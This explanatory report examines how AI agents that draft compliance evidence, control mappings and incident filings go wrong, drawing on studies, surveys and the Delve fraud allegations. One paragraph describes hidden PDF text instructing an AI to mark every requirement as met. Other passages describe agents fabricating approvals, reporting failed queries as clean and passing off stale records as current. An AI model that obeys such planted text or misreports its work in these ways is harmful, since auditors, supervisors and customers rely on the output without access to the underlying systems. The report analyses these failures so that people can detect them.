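# Reliability of AI agents that produce compliance evidence and incident reports

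## What compliance agents produce and who relies on it

A compliance agent is a large language model that plans steps and uses tools, such as searches, database queries and file access, to do a company's regulatory paperwork. It gathers proof that the company's security measures work, matches that proof to laws and standards, and drafts the reports that authorities require after an incident. There is a lot of this paperwork. In a 2025 survey by the software company Strike Graph, 42.6% of the executives and security leaders were handling four or more sets of rules at once, according to BetaNews' *Organizations don’t trust agentic AI when it comes to compliance* (2025). People outside the company act on these documents, and most of them cannot inspect the underlying systems.

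### The documents and their readers

Every quarter, a hypothetical payment firm licensed in the EU reviews which employees can log in to its payment database. That review is a control, a measure an organisation takes to meet a requirement in a framework. Some frameworks are laws, such as DORA (the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for the financial sector) and NIS2 (the EU's cybersecurity directive, for a wider range of industries). Others, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, are standards that companies adopt mostly because customers expect it. Compliance evidence is the set of records the firm offers as proof that the control exists and worked, such as the exported list of users, the ticket in which a manager approved it, and the log entry for closing a former employee's account.

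The firm's larger customers want a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) defines it as an independent accounting firm's attestation report on whether a company's security controls are effectively designed. The report can include controls over other matters, such as privacy and availability. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a period of time. In an attestation, the auditor signs an opinion on a claim that the company's management has already made.

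ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) illustrates the division of labour. It covers the British cloud-hosting company's controls from August 2024 to July 2025. A manager asserts that the controls operated effectively, "to the best of our knowledge and belief". An auditor in Tampa, Florida, gives the opinion that they did, in all material respects, and roughly 125 pages of controls and tests follow. The auditor restricts use of the report to ANS, its customers and prospective customers, its business partners, their advisers, and regulators with enough background to understand it.

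Hardly any of these people could inspect ANS's servers. A hosting company cannot let every prospective customer into its systems, and trying to would create a security problem. They rely on the report instead. *System and Organization Controls*, from the AICPA, the American accountants' body that runs the scheme, describes such reports as information that users need to assess the risks of outsourcing. ANS runs part of its service on Microsoft Azure, but the auditor's examination excluded Microsoft's controls. The auditor also signed the report in October 2025, ten weeks after the period it covered had ended, and warned against projecting its conclusions into the future.

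An incident notification goes to a different reader, the firm's financial supervisor. Suppose a faulty update takes the payment firm's service down for an afternoon. The firm must classify the incident, which means deciding whether it meets the legal threshold for reporting. If it does, the firm must report it to the supervisor in stages and within legal time limits. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) sets out the form, which has 15 fields of general information, 10 for the initial notification, 35 for the intermediate report and 16 for the final report. The firm must ensure that the information is complete and accurate, although in the first two stages it must give estimates where accurate data are not yet available. The supervisor's staff do not have the firm's logs, so in the first hours they probably have little beyond the form.

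### From requirement to submission

Staff used to collect audit evidence by hand. They took screenshots of cloud consoles, exported settings and pasted them into work papers, which typically took more than a hundred hours per audit, according to *AI Trust OS* (2026). Early versions of platforms such as Vanta, Drata and Secureframe automated part of this work. They connected to services such as AWS (cloud hosting), GitHub (code storage) and Okta (login management), pulled settings on a schedule and attached them to a fixed list of controls, following rules that a person had written in advance. With an agent, the language model also chooses where to look, which records are good enough and what to write about them.

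For the access review, the payment firm's agent would go through six steps:

1. It reads the requirement, say that only authorised staff may reach customer data.
2. It queries the login system for current accounts and the ticketing system for signs of a review.
3. From perhaps forty tickets that mention access, it selects the two that look like the reviews of March and June.
4. It maps them to the requirement. A control mapping is a statement of which controls meet which requirements, wholly or in part.
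5. It writes a paragraph of explanation for the auditor.
6. It submits the package, or hands it to a colleague who does.

After an outage, the agent follows the same steps with different material. It reads the Commission's form, takes its facts from monitoring logs, and writes its report for a supervisor.

Muth and Margraf (2026), in *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, built and tested a system of this type for IT-Grundschutz, a German government security standard. The system uses five agents to read the company's documents, list its assets and how they depend on one another, rate how much protection each asset needs, assign the relevant modules of the standard, and check each requirement. For each requirement, the final agent retrieves passages from the company's documents, marks the requirement as met, unmet, partly met or dispensable, and cites the passage that supports its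 verdict. Because real audit files are confidential, the researchers used RecPlast GmbH, a fictitious manufacturer, and scored the system against expert answers in the complete audit file that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has published for it.

### Three levels of autonomy

What matters most to the auditor or supervisor at the other end is who had the last word. There are three levels:

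- Drafting: the agent drafts and a person writes the final text.
- Approval: the agent writes the text and a named person approves it before it leaves. The point at which the agent must stop and wait is an approval gate.
- Filing alone: the agent submits without a person in between.

Drafting and approval are hard to separate in practice. Someone who changes three words of a draft and sends it has approved it, regardless of how the firm's procedure defines authorship.

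The available surveys cover compliance work in general rather than filings, and companies that sell compliance software or advice ran nearly all of them. In these surveys, using AI for drafting is common and full autonomy is rare. Optro's *Internal Audit's Evolution from Watchdog to Strategic Partner Reaches an AI Crossroads* (2026), a survey of more than 200 internal auditors, found that 66% use generative AI to draft or summarise reports, 24% automate testing and sampling, and 8% routinely use autonomous agents. In CUBE's *Compliance and risk teams are handling regulatory change faster* (2026), which covers more than 2,000 senior practitioners in 11 countries, 10% let AI act autonomously in compliance and risk workflows, while 57% do not yet trust its output for critical decisions. Moody's *Navigating the shift*, an undated survey of 600 professionals, comes closest to measuring the three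 levels. It found that 47% of organisations have AI recommend and a person decide, 27% allow some autonomy under audits and monitoring, and 4.5% trust AI to act fully on its own.

The low figures (4.5%, 8% and 10%) are fairly close, even though the samples are very different. They probably overstate how common autonomous filing is, since an agent that closes duplicate alerts also acts autonomously. It is harder to tell whether use is growing. Strike Graph found that 10.6% of its respondents had adopted agentic AI for compliance in 2025. A year later, ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) found that nearly one in four firms were experimenting with it, but experimenting is not the same as adopting, and the survey covered only financial firms. Headline adoption rates are even less useful. The figure of more than 83% in konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), which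 the vendor paid for, counts any use of AI tools.

Sellers' claims about results should be considered separately. KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* says that AI already fills in 50 to 70 percent of suspicious activity report narratives (the accounts that banks send to authorities about possible financial crime). The figure comes from KPMG's own qualitative research, and it is unclear whether it means a share of each narrative or of all narratives. KPMG also holds that regulators will not accept AI as the final actor on a case, which would rule out AI filing these reports on its own.

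There is little independent evidence about live use. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviews 49 sources in a neighbouring field and warns against reading them as 49 deployments. The available research is consistent with the surveys. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) describes compliance teams as using chat assistants for rough drafts and checking the clauses themselves. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agent designs that leave the final decision to a person. The typical agent in 2026 therefore most likely works at the level of drafting or approval. It is uncertain how much protection that gives. ACA Group found that 60% of firms review AI output continuously but only 38% have a formal programme to test it, so many of the people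 who approve this text have no measured error rate to go by.

### How the output goes wrong

Most errors in an agent's compliance work fall into one of five types:

- Fabrication: the evidence describes an event, record or source that does not exist, such as a ticket for a June review that nobody held. The term applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive.
- Omission: something that belongs in the file is missing, such as a second database that the review never covered.
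- Wrong mapping: the record is genuine but does not meet the requirement to which the agent has attached it, or meets only part of it.
- Wrong classification: the agent puts a case in the wrong legal or risk category, for instance by treating a reportable outage as minor.
- Stale fact: the statement was true when the agent read the source and is false when the document reaches its reader.

Muth and Margraf's results cover four of the five. Omission was severe, as the best of their five models at finding assets found only 75 of the 134 in the reference file. A server missing from that list drops out of the whole security plan. The researchers traced every extra item back to the company's documents, so the models had invented no assets. But when asked how the systems depend on each other, the models often invented links that are typical of IT in general, such as a certain type of database behind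 a web server, but that the documents didn't support. The model with the best combined score found 70% of the true dependencies, but only 44% of those it proposed were right. In mapping, the best model made 102 of the 137 correct assignments and added 162 wrong ones.

The models did worst at classification. On the final check of 3,497 requirements, the best model was right 32% of the time. The reference answer was "yes, implemented" for 2,854 of them, so a program that always answered yes would have scored about 82%. The models mostly erred toward "no". Muth and Margraf attribute this to the models' inability to tell a document that mentions a security measure from one that proves it is in place, even though they could find the relevant passages. For an auditor, a false "no" is less harmful than a false "yes" because it wastes time but doesn't hide a weakness, though a model with 32% accuracy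 is still of little use.

These rates should not carry over directly to the strongest models of late 2026, because Muth and Margraf tested small or older models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Stronger models may do better, but RecPlast's documents are tidier than a real company's, and Muth and Margraf expect real data to be harder.

Some omissions have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) describes an agent that checked for manipulative design in the web portals where Californians can request their personal data. Timeouts, identity checks and unstable page elements stopped it on some sites. Such a gap is harmless if the agent's report marks it, but otherwise readers may assume the agent covered everything. Evidence can also become inaccurate if the systems change between collection and submission.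 *AI Trust OS* notes this problem with manual collection, and scheduled collection only shortens the interval. A model's knowledge of the law can also become outdated because, as Liu and colleagues point out, its weights stay fixed after training while regulations change.

All five errors can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Fraud requires a person who intends to deceive the auditor, such as a manager who tells the agent to document a review that never took place, or who notices that the ticket does not exist and sends the page anyway. That page may look identical to one with an unintended model error. The allegations against the compliance start-up Delve concern people's conduct, so they fall under fraud rather than model error. The two need different remedies. Checking each statement against the source system catches many model errors, but someone who controls the source system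 can change the record before the check runs. ANS's auditor lists human error and the circumvention of controls among the limits of any control system.

### How small error rates add up

The European Commission's form has 60 fields by the intermediate report. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each field right, and errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 60 right is 0.98^60, or about 30%. About seven forms in ten would contain at least one error, and the average form would contain 1.2. The table gives the chance of a fully correct form at other accuracies and stages.

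| Accuracy per field | Initial notification (25 fields) | Through the intermediate report (60) | Through the final report (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 5% | 2% |
| 98% | 60% | 30% | 22% |
| 99% | 78% | 55% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 93% |

Not every field applies to every incident, and a misspelt contact name matters less than a wrong number of affected clients. The table is only a guide to scale and does not predict how any particular agent will perform.

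The 98% is also an average, which can hide failure on the cases that matter. Atri built a system that sorts contract clauses into compliant, non-compliant and "needs human review", and caps errors among the automatic decisions at 2%. Only about 0.6% of clauses in the test data were positive examples, so a program that marked every clause non-compliant would have had an error rate of about 0.6% and met the cap without finding any positives. Atri's model recovers about 98% of the positives in its best configuration, but meeting the cap would not by itself distinguish it from that program.

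Independence is the weaker assumption because many fields on the form depend on the same few facts. The times of occurrence and recovery determine the duration and largely the downtime, and the number of affected clients determines the percentage. If the agent takes the wrong start time from a log, several fields will be wrong. As a simplification, suppose that each of 20 facts determines three of the 60 fields, and that the agent gets each fact right 98% of the time. The chance of a fully correct form rises to about 67%. The average number of errors stays at 1.2, but errors now occur in groups of three. Muth and Margraf describe the same mechanism in their audit, where one missing dependency makes every later calculation of protection needs along that chain wrong.

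Clustering therefore leaves more forms free of errors but makes the errors in the remaining forms harder to find. A form with one stray error often contradicts itself, and a careful reader can spot that. But if a form has a wrong start time and its duration and downtime agree with it, a reader could find the mistake only by checking the original log. Clustered errors can also extend beyond one company. Where supervisors permit it, DORA's rules let a technology supplier file a single report on behalf of all the financial firms in one country that its outage affected, so a wrong fact in that report is wrong for every one of them.

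## Collecting evidence without inventing it

An auditor who accepts a user list or a log entry trusts that it reflects something that happened in the company's systems. An agent can invent such evidence without leaving a visible sign, because it describes records it never retrieved as fluently as those it did. Auditing standards predate these agents, but their tests for evidence also apply to what agents produce.

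### What auditors ask of evidence

SOC 2 audits follow the AICPA's attestation standards, mainly AT-C sections 105 and 205. Audits of companies listed in the United States follow the standards of the PCAOB, which regulates their auditors, and its standard on evidence is AS 1105. Both bodies require evidence to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it to support the conclusion, and appropriate, meaning it is reliable and relevant to the control in question. Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it.

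Under AS 1105, evidence that the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained second-hand, and an original is more reliable than a copy. An agent's summary of a log is therefore weak evidence even when it is accurate, and the auditor should ask for the log. When the company produces the information, the auditor must also test whether it is accurate and complete.

In an audit of the payment firm's quarterly access reviews over a full year, a list of people who can use the office printers would be irrelevant, and a genuine review from the previous year would cover the wrong period. Completeness concerns the population, which is the full set of items from which the auditor draws a sample. If the list of database accounts leaves out contractors, the auditor learns nothing about contractors from a sample of that list, even if every sampled account passes.

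The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is revising these rules. Its main draft, published in February 2026, has stronger provisions on evidence and risk assessment, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026). The board had not issued a final standard by 22 August, so the existing sections still applied then.

### Records an agent collects and documents it writes

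An agent that exports login settings copies existing data, so anyone with access can repeat the export and compare the results. If an agent writes an access policy or a risk assessment, there is no original to compare it with. A reviewer has to check each statement, such as a claim that the firm deletes customer data after five years. Even an accurate policy proves only that the firm has adopted a rule, and the firm needs records to show that staff follow it.

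*From Regulation to Implementation* (Bücheler, Watson and Richards, 2026) tested how well models write two compliance documents. One was the data protection impact assessment that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The other was part of a battery passport, a digital record of what a battery contains. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three small open models four prompts for each document and ran every combination 20 times, which produced 800 documents.

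Whatever the prompt, the models included nearly all the required fields in the battery passport, which has a fixed template. They were less consistent on the impact assessment, which has no such template. When the prompt contained only the text of the law, three of the five models scored about 0.5 out of 1 for including the same fields from one run to the next. A prompt that listed 21 required items raised those scores to between 0.77 and 0.78, so a firm that asks for the same assessment twice may still get different fields. Across all prompts, the models often left out how long the company would keep the data and what risk would remain after its safeguards.

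Complete documents could still be unusable. Of the 400 battery passports, 63.2% fitted the published data format, but only 13 passed a full check of their structure. More instruction reduced the share that fitted the format, from 98% when the prompt added only the regulation to 5% when it added the full template, annotated law and background.

Bücheler and colleagues scored whether the required content was present, not whether it was true, so an invented retention period would have counted as a completed field. The same problem affects any compliance product that reports a file as "100% complete" because every box has text in it.

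### How collection fails

The most dangerous failure is a query that fails but appears to have found no problems. For example, if the agent queries the login system for all accounts without two-factor authentication and gets an empty list, every account may be protected. But the agent's own account may also have lacked permission to see the others, or the connection may have dropped and the software returned nothing instead of an error. If the agent writes "no exceptions found", a reviewer sees a pass in all three cases. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs the system's response code and the number of accounts examined. Finding no exceptions among 214 accounts is evidence, but if the number examined is zero, the query failed.

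In *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI (2025) removed the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and asked the questions anyway. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI put the rate of deceptive answers at 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning turned on. These rates should not be applied to a compliance agent, because newer models have replaced both and a missing chart is different from a failed database query. But the nearly tenfold gap between two models from the same company suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. A firm can run a similar test by disconnecting a data source and seeing what the agent writes.

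An agent may also fill a gap in the record with plausible text. For example, the auditor's template has fields for who approved the review and when, but the ticket has no approver. The agent enters the head of IT, who approved the last three reviews, and a date near the end of the quarter. Muth and Margraf's models invented links between systems in much the same way. The reviewer sees a complete entry in the usual style, and the only warning may be that the name and date don't link to a source or that the ticket number doesn't open a ticket.

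This kind of invention has appeared in published professional work. In 2025, Deloitte Australia wrote an assurance review for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed that the review cited research that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o-based tool, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the review's recommendations still stood. An outsider caught these errors because anyone can look up a book or a judgment. An invented ticket number in a private system is much harder to catch because only people with access to that system can check it.

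An agent can make old records look current. If it can't find June's user list, it may attach March's and name the file "Q2 access review". The compliance platform then stamps the file with the upload date. A reviewer who opens the original may see a March date inside. If the agent has retyped the list into a table, that date is lost, and the reviewer would have to notice that someone hired in April is missing.

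Sampling from the wrong population is harder to notice because every item in the sample can be genuine. Suppose the agent must test whether the firm closes the accounts of departing employees within a day. It draws 25 cases from the tickets marked "account closed" and finds that all 25 were on time. But an account that nobody closed never produced such a ticket, so the sample could not include the worst failures. The tickets all look fine to a reviewer, who can find the problem only by checking how the agent defined the population. The agent should have started from the personnel department's list of leavers.

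Policies cause a different confusion because companies write them in the present tense. "All laptops are encrypted" may describe the laptops as they are now or a goal that management hasn't met yet. An agent that relies on this sentence to report that encryption is in place may be wrong, even though it quotes a real document correctly. Grounding, which means tying each statement to a source record that supports it, will not catch the error if the check accepts a policy as the source. Even when the citation works, the reviewer has to ask for other evidence, such as an export of encryption settings from the laptops.

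Finally, a document the agent reads may contain instructions aimed at it. A supplier could add white text on a white background to a PDF, telling any AI system to mark every requirement as met. A language model receives its user's instructions and the supplier's document as text in the same input, and it can mistake the supplier's text for the user's instructions. The reviewer would then see a favourable assessment and a PDF that looks normal on screen. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page would expose the hidden instructions. Giving the agent read-only access also helps, because a successful attack can then distort a report but can't change the underlying records.

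### The Delve allegations

The largest public dispute about invented compliance evidence concerns Delve, a start-up that promised to get companies through audits in days using AI agents. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the company had reached a valuation of $300 million and joined the accelerator Y Combinator, which later dropped it. The accusations come from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous investigation by people at several client companies, based on their accounts and on audit reports from a spreadsheet that Delve had left publicly accessible.

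DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence to accept with a click, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, a list of ten standard risks and three simulated security incidents. When the author's company forgot to enrol some existing employees, Delve allegedly marked their training, background checks and device security as passed, using the same text for each person. Most seriously, draft reports allegedly contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had supplied a description of its company. If the auditor signs such a draft without doing its own tests, the evidence has had no independent review.

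The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and one sentence about device security appeared in 493 of them. A shared sentence alone doesn't prove the claim, made in some accounts, that the 493 reports were nearly identical. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve argued in a statement on 20 March 2026 that overlap is expected because compliance platforms let customers adopt a fixed set of controls. The company called its templates "starting points only" and said that customers were responsible for finalising their own materials.

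Shared control descriptions fit that defence, but shared test results are much harder to explain. All 259 Type 2 reports in the leak stated that the audited company had no security incidents, no significant changes in key personnel and no departing customers in the period. Even if 95% of companies lost no customer in such a period, which is a generous assumption, the chance that 259 independent companies all lost none would be about two in a million. Delve's best remaining reply is that these were drafts, as its chief executive told customers after the leak, and that an auditor could still have changed them. Delve maintains that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a post by a seller of whistleblowing software. The leak is therefore strong evidence that someone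 wrote the results in advance, but weaker evidence of what each auditor did before signing.

Very little of this involves language model errors. DeepDelver describes the product as "practically devoid" of real AI, and most of the alleged fabrication involves templates, Delve staff who marked checks as passed, and customers who clicked "accept". The author admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. By the same account, the product's AI assistant flagged the evidence as insufficient more than half the time.

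The clearest exception is a tool that answered security questionnaires sent by customers' clients. It answered about 70% of the questions, partly by drawing on the adopted policies. It stated that the author's company managed its devices centrally, regularly practised restoring backups and had undergone a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by hired specialists). According to DeepDelver, none of this was true. The software turned a false policy into dozens of false answers to outsiders, and a more accurate model would have done the same if it had relied on the same policies.

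WeMoral reports that in April Delve's founders apologised for the inconvenience, offered free re-audits and accused a "malicious actor" of taking company data. The same post reports a class action over "sham security audits", filed in federal court in California on 21 April. Other suits name Delve because it was a supplier to Mercor, a recruitment company that suffered a data breach in March. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *Five Lawsuits Mercor Data Breach Litigation Breakdown* lists one in Texas, with an amended complaint dated 5 April. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed class action that accuses Mercor, Delve and another supplier of negligently failing to protect personal information. These are all civil complaints, so they contain allegations, not court findings. A ruling on the breach would not necessarily decide whether Delve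 faked evidence.

The accounting profession has responded by looking for identical work across clients during AICPA peer review, in which accountants inspect the work of other firms. Identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests can now lead reviewers to classify an audit as failing professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Reviewers may need to compare about five SOC 2 audits from one firm with each other and with earlier years, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*. A customer with a single report can't make that comparison but can still ask whether the findings are plausible. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends this question among others, and treats zero incidents across dozens of organisations as a reason for scrutiny.

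This method works well against copied templates but would probably work less well against a language model, which can write 259 differently worded accounts of reviews that never happened.

### Having the agent write the check

One way to limit invention is to have the agent write a query that ordinary software runs. The agent still decides what to look for, but the result comes from the system. Suppose 214 accounts can log in to the payment firm's database. Employees use 206 of them through the company's login system. The other eight exist only in the database, where engineers created them for automated jobs. In the June review, a manager recorded decisions on 203 employee accounts, so 11 accounts have not been reviewed.

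Suppose the first agent writes the evidence itself. It requests a list of accounts from the login system but receives only the first 200, because the system returns long lists in pages. It finds the June ticket and writes, "All 200 accounts with access to the payment database were reviewed on 12 June. No exceptions." The ticket is real and the date is right, so the reviewer has no reason to suspect that the total is wrong or that 11 accounts are missing from the review.

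The second agent writes this query instead:

```
SELECT a.account
FROM database_accounts a
LEFT JOIN review_decisions r
  ON r.account = a.account
  AND r.decided_on BETWEEN '2026-04-01' AND '2026-06-30'
WHERE r.account IS NULL;
```

The query returns every account in the database that has no review decision dated between April and June. A fixed program runs it and saves the query, the time, the number of accounts examined and the result, ideally in hash-linked records that make later changes detectable. The program reports that it examined 214 accounts and found 11 without a decision. The agent may still write the covering paragraph, but the program inserts the numbers.

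The query can also be wrong. If the agent uses the login system's list in place of the database's own, the program will find only three unreviewed accounts every quarter and miss the eight that belong to automated jobs. But the mistake is now in one line that a database engineer can read, and the engineer needs to approve the query only once unless somebody changes it. If the account list fails to load, the query returns no rows, which looks like a perfect review. The program should therefore stop on any error and compare the number of accounts examined with a separate count from the database.

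A query of this kind can't show whether the manager thought about the decisions. If the timestamps show 203 approvals in four minutes, a person should ask about it.

Engineers call the general method policy as code: they write a rule as a program that tests whether a system complies. Opirskyy, Vakhula and colleagues, in *Agent-driven security as code for NIS2 compliance in regulated cloud environments*, had an agent write such rules for Article 21 of NIS2, which lists the security measures that companies must take. They built a simulated company on Amazon's cloud with about 100 resources and planted five groups of faults:

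- a storage area without encryption or access logs
- a database without automatic backups
- an administration port open to the whole internet
- no password policy
- activity logging in only one of several regions

The agent received the text of the law, related security controls and a summary of the company's systems. It wrote eight rules in Rego, a language for policy checks. A separate program then applied them to the files that describe the planned cloud setup, and any violation blocked deployment. The researchers judged six of the rules correct as written and fixed two. With those fixes, the program caught all the planted faults, and the setup passed after the researchers repaired it.

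One of the two fixes was more important than the researchers' description of it as minor suggests. The agent's logging rule did not account for multiple regions, and one of the planted faults was logging in only one region. Without the fix, the rule would most likely have passed a system that violated the requirement, and a reliable program and a genuine log would have supported the wrong answer. A person caught the error by reading the rule before anyone relied on it.

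The study shows that the method can work, but it is too small to give a precise error rate. Two of the eight rules were faulty, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. Opirskyy and colleagues also planted the faults, corrected the rules and judged the outcome themselves, and did not report how often the rules raised false alarms. Their claim that the agent saved days of work rests on an estimate of how long an engineer would have taken.

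The timing of a check limits what it can prove. Rules that check the planned setup cannot detect changes that someone later makes by hand. When the researchers manually switched off encryption on one storage area, a separate monitoring rule raised an alert, and the agent's rules found the same fault when run against the live system. For a Type 2 audit, the firm would need such results throughout the audit period, because a check on deployment day covers only that day.

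Code cannot enforce some requirements. Article 21 requires security training, and the agent only left a note that code could not enforce that clause. The firm still needs attendance records and someone who can confirm that the training took place. A ready-made document is easiest to accept for controls like this, where it is also hardest to test against a system.

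## Matching controls to the right legal and standard requirements

Genuine evidence can still mislead an auditor if the agent attaches it to the wrong requirement. The payment firm's access review is one control, but the firm must comply with several frameworks, each with its own rules on who may log in. The agent must work out which of those rules the review satisfies, and how fully.

Three of the rules on access rights look interchangeable but call for different things. Under Control 5.18 of ISO/IEC 27002, the companion standard that explains ISO/IEC 27001's security controls, a company should grant, review, change and remove access rights according to its own policy. Requirement 7.2.4 of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, calls for a review of all user accounts at least every six months. Article 21 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, which details DORA's security rules,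 requires financial firms to withdraw access without undue delay when someone's employment ends.

Software that compares texts by meaning will place these three requirements close together, but the duties differ. Under the ISO control, the firm chooses how often to review, so a yearly review may be enough, but it would break the PCI rule. The DORA time limit runs from the day a person leaves, regardless of the review schedule.

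### Five relations between requirements

NIST, the US standards agency, published a method for recording such differences in Interagency Report 8477 (2024). One part of the method treats each requirement as a set of demands and classifies the relationship between two sets as one of five types, including overlap, which NIST calls "intersects with".

| Relation of A to B | Requirement A | Requirement B | Does meeting A meet B? |
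|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Review every account each quarter | Check all accounts once a quarter | Yes |
| Subset | Review administrator accounts each quarter | Review every account each quarter | In part |
| Superset | Review every account each quarter | Review administrator accounts each quarter | Yes |
| Overlap | Review employee and contractor accounts | Review contractor and supplier accounts | In part |
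| None | Review every account each quarter | Back up the database daily | No |

Mappers also record whether they compared the wording, the meaning or the practical effect of the two requirements. The ISO control and the PCI rule both use the word "review", but they overlap only in part because PCI adds a fixed interval and ISO also covers granting and removing access. An agent that writes "5.18 maps to 7.2.4" omits how the two requirements relate, which the auditor most needs to know.

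### Why a chain of overlaps proves nothing

Suppose the agent has two correct mappings. PCI requirement 7.2.4 overlaps with ISO control 5.18 because both require reviews. ISO control 5.18 overlaps with the DORA rule because both require removing access. The agent concludes that evidence of the PCI review also satisfies DORA.

Suppose an engineer leaves the payment firm on 10 January, and nobody closes her account until the half-yearly review in June. The firm has complied with PCI DSS requirement 7.2.4 because it reviewed every account within six months, but it has broken the DORA rule for about five months. The chain failed because 7.2.4 overlaps with the part of the ISO control about reviewing access, while the DORA rule overlaps with the part about removing it. PCI DSS requirement 8.2.5 covers people who leave, so the agent should have looked for evidence of that instead.

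If A overlaps B and B overlaps C, A may or may not overlap C. We can infer from a chain of links that A contains all of C only if every link is "equal" or "superset". A tool that maps every framework to one central list of controls should therefore store the relation for each link and stop following the chain at the first partial link.

Companies often rewrite laws as short rules in a library of controls. Each rewrite is itself a mapping, which is easy to overlook. Atri gives an example from HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Section 164.312(a)(1) limits access to "persons or software programs" that have access rights, but the library rule in the example leaves out software programs and mentions only authorised workforce members, with unique user IDs and role-based permissions. A policy clause about staff logins fits that rule well, and Atri expects the system to score it highly. If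 the payment firm's rules had the same gap, they would not cover its eight accounts for automated jobs, and every later check would still pass.

### Wrong, partial and missing mappings

The easiest citation error to catch is a clause that doesn't exist. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002 numbers its 34 technological controls from 8.1 to 8.34, so a citation of 8.41 must be wrong, and a simple program can detect it by comparing each citation with the list of valid numbers. The same program would accept an access review cited as evidence for 5.17, which exists but concerns passwords and other login credentials. Someone has to read the clause next to the evidence to catch that error.

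Old editions cause a similar problem. The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 put access reviews under A.9.2.5, and the 2022 edition moved them to 5.18. A reader who knows the standard will recognise A.9.2.5 as out of date. The error is harder to spot when a new edition reuses a number, as with A.8.2, which covered information classification in 2013 and covers privileged access rights in 2022. A model that learned mostly from older documents may cite a valid number with the wrong content, so each mapping should name the edition.

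When an agent reports partial coverage as full, the error is harder to notice because everything the agent cites may be true. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack et al., 2026) describes real cases from South Korea's privacy regulator that GPT-5 misjudged. In one, an organisation had obtained consent forms from its employees, but the forms omitted the retention period and the right to refuse, both of which Article 15(2) of the Korean privacy law requires. In another, an organisation told people about a data breach soon after its investigation produced results. The law requires notice without delay, and that duty had begun four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach. A reviewer therefore has to check whether a signed form is missing any required elements, and whether a dated notice was sent on time, counting from when the duty began.

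A reviewer can find a requirement the agent missed only by starting from a full list of requirements, because the agent's answer won't mention it. In a third case from Kim and colleagues, a data breach drew attention to the organisation's security measures, and GPT-5 overlooked Article 24-2(1), which prohibits processing resident registration numbers without a legal exception. The same mistake can affect a whole filing if the agent picks the wrong reporting regime after an incident.

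### Counting the errors

Suppose experts agree that there are 200 correct pairs of controls and requirements. The agent proposes 220 pairs, and 165 of them are right. Two measures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of proposed pairs that are right: 165 / 220 = 75%.
- Recall is the share of correct pairs that the agent found: 165 / 200 = 82.5%.

The 55 wrong pairs mainly harm the auditor, who may accept evidence that doesn't support a requirement and then sign an opinion based on it. The 35 missing pairs mainly harm the company, which has done the work but appears to have gaps and may pay for a second control it doesn't need. The harm is greater if the agent overlooks a requirement altogether, because the company may then build no control and learn of the requirement from its regulator.

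Researchers often combine precision and recall into one measure, the F1 score, which is 78.6% here. F1 gives the two equal weight, so it can hide a large gap between them, such as the 74% recall and 39% precision of Muth and Margraf's best mapping model.

Recall and precision have the reverse meaning in studies that look for violations, because a correct hit is a violation that the system found. Low recall means missed violations, which harm the auditor, and low precision means false alarms, which take up the company's time.

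### Retrieving the text of the requirement

A model that cites clauses from memory depends on what its training data contained. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis* (Mariyanayagam, 2026) measured how much this helps. An expert at Stratsys, a Swedish seller of compliance software, listed 93 security risks and matched each to one ISO/IEC 27002 control and one clause of the NIS2 guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to name the clauses, either from memory or by choosing among five candidates from a search. The table shows how often they named exactly the right one.

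| Source of the clause | GPT-5.1, memory | GPT-5.1, retrieval | Claude Opus 4.6, memory | Claude Opus 4.6, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27002 | 43.0% | 79.6% | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| ENISA guidance on NIS2 | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 35.5% |

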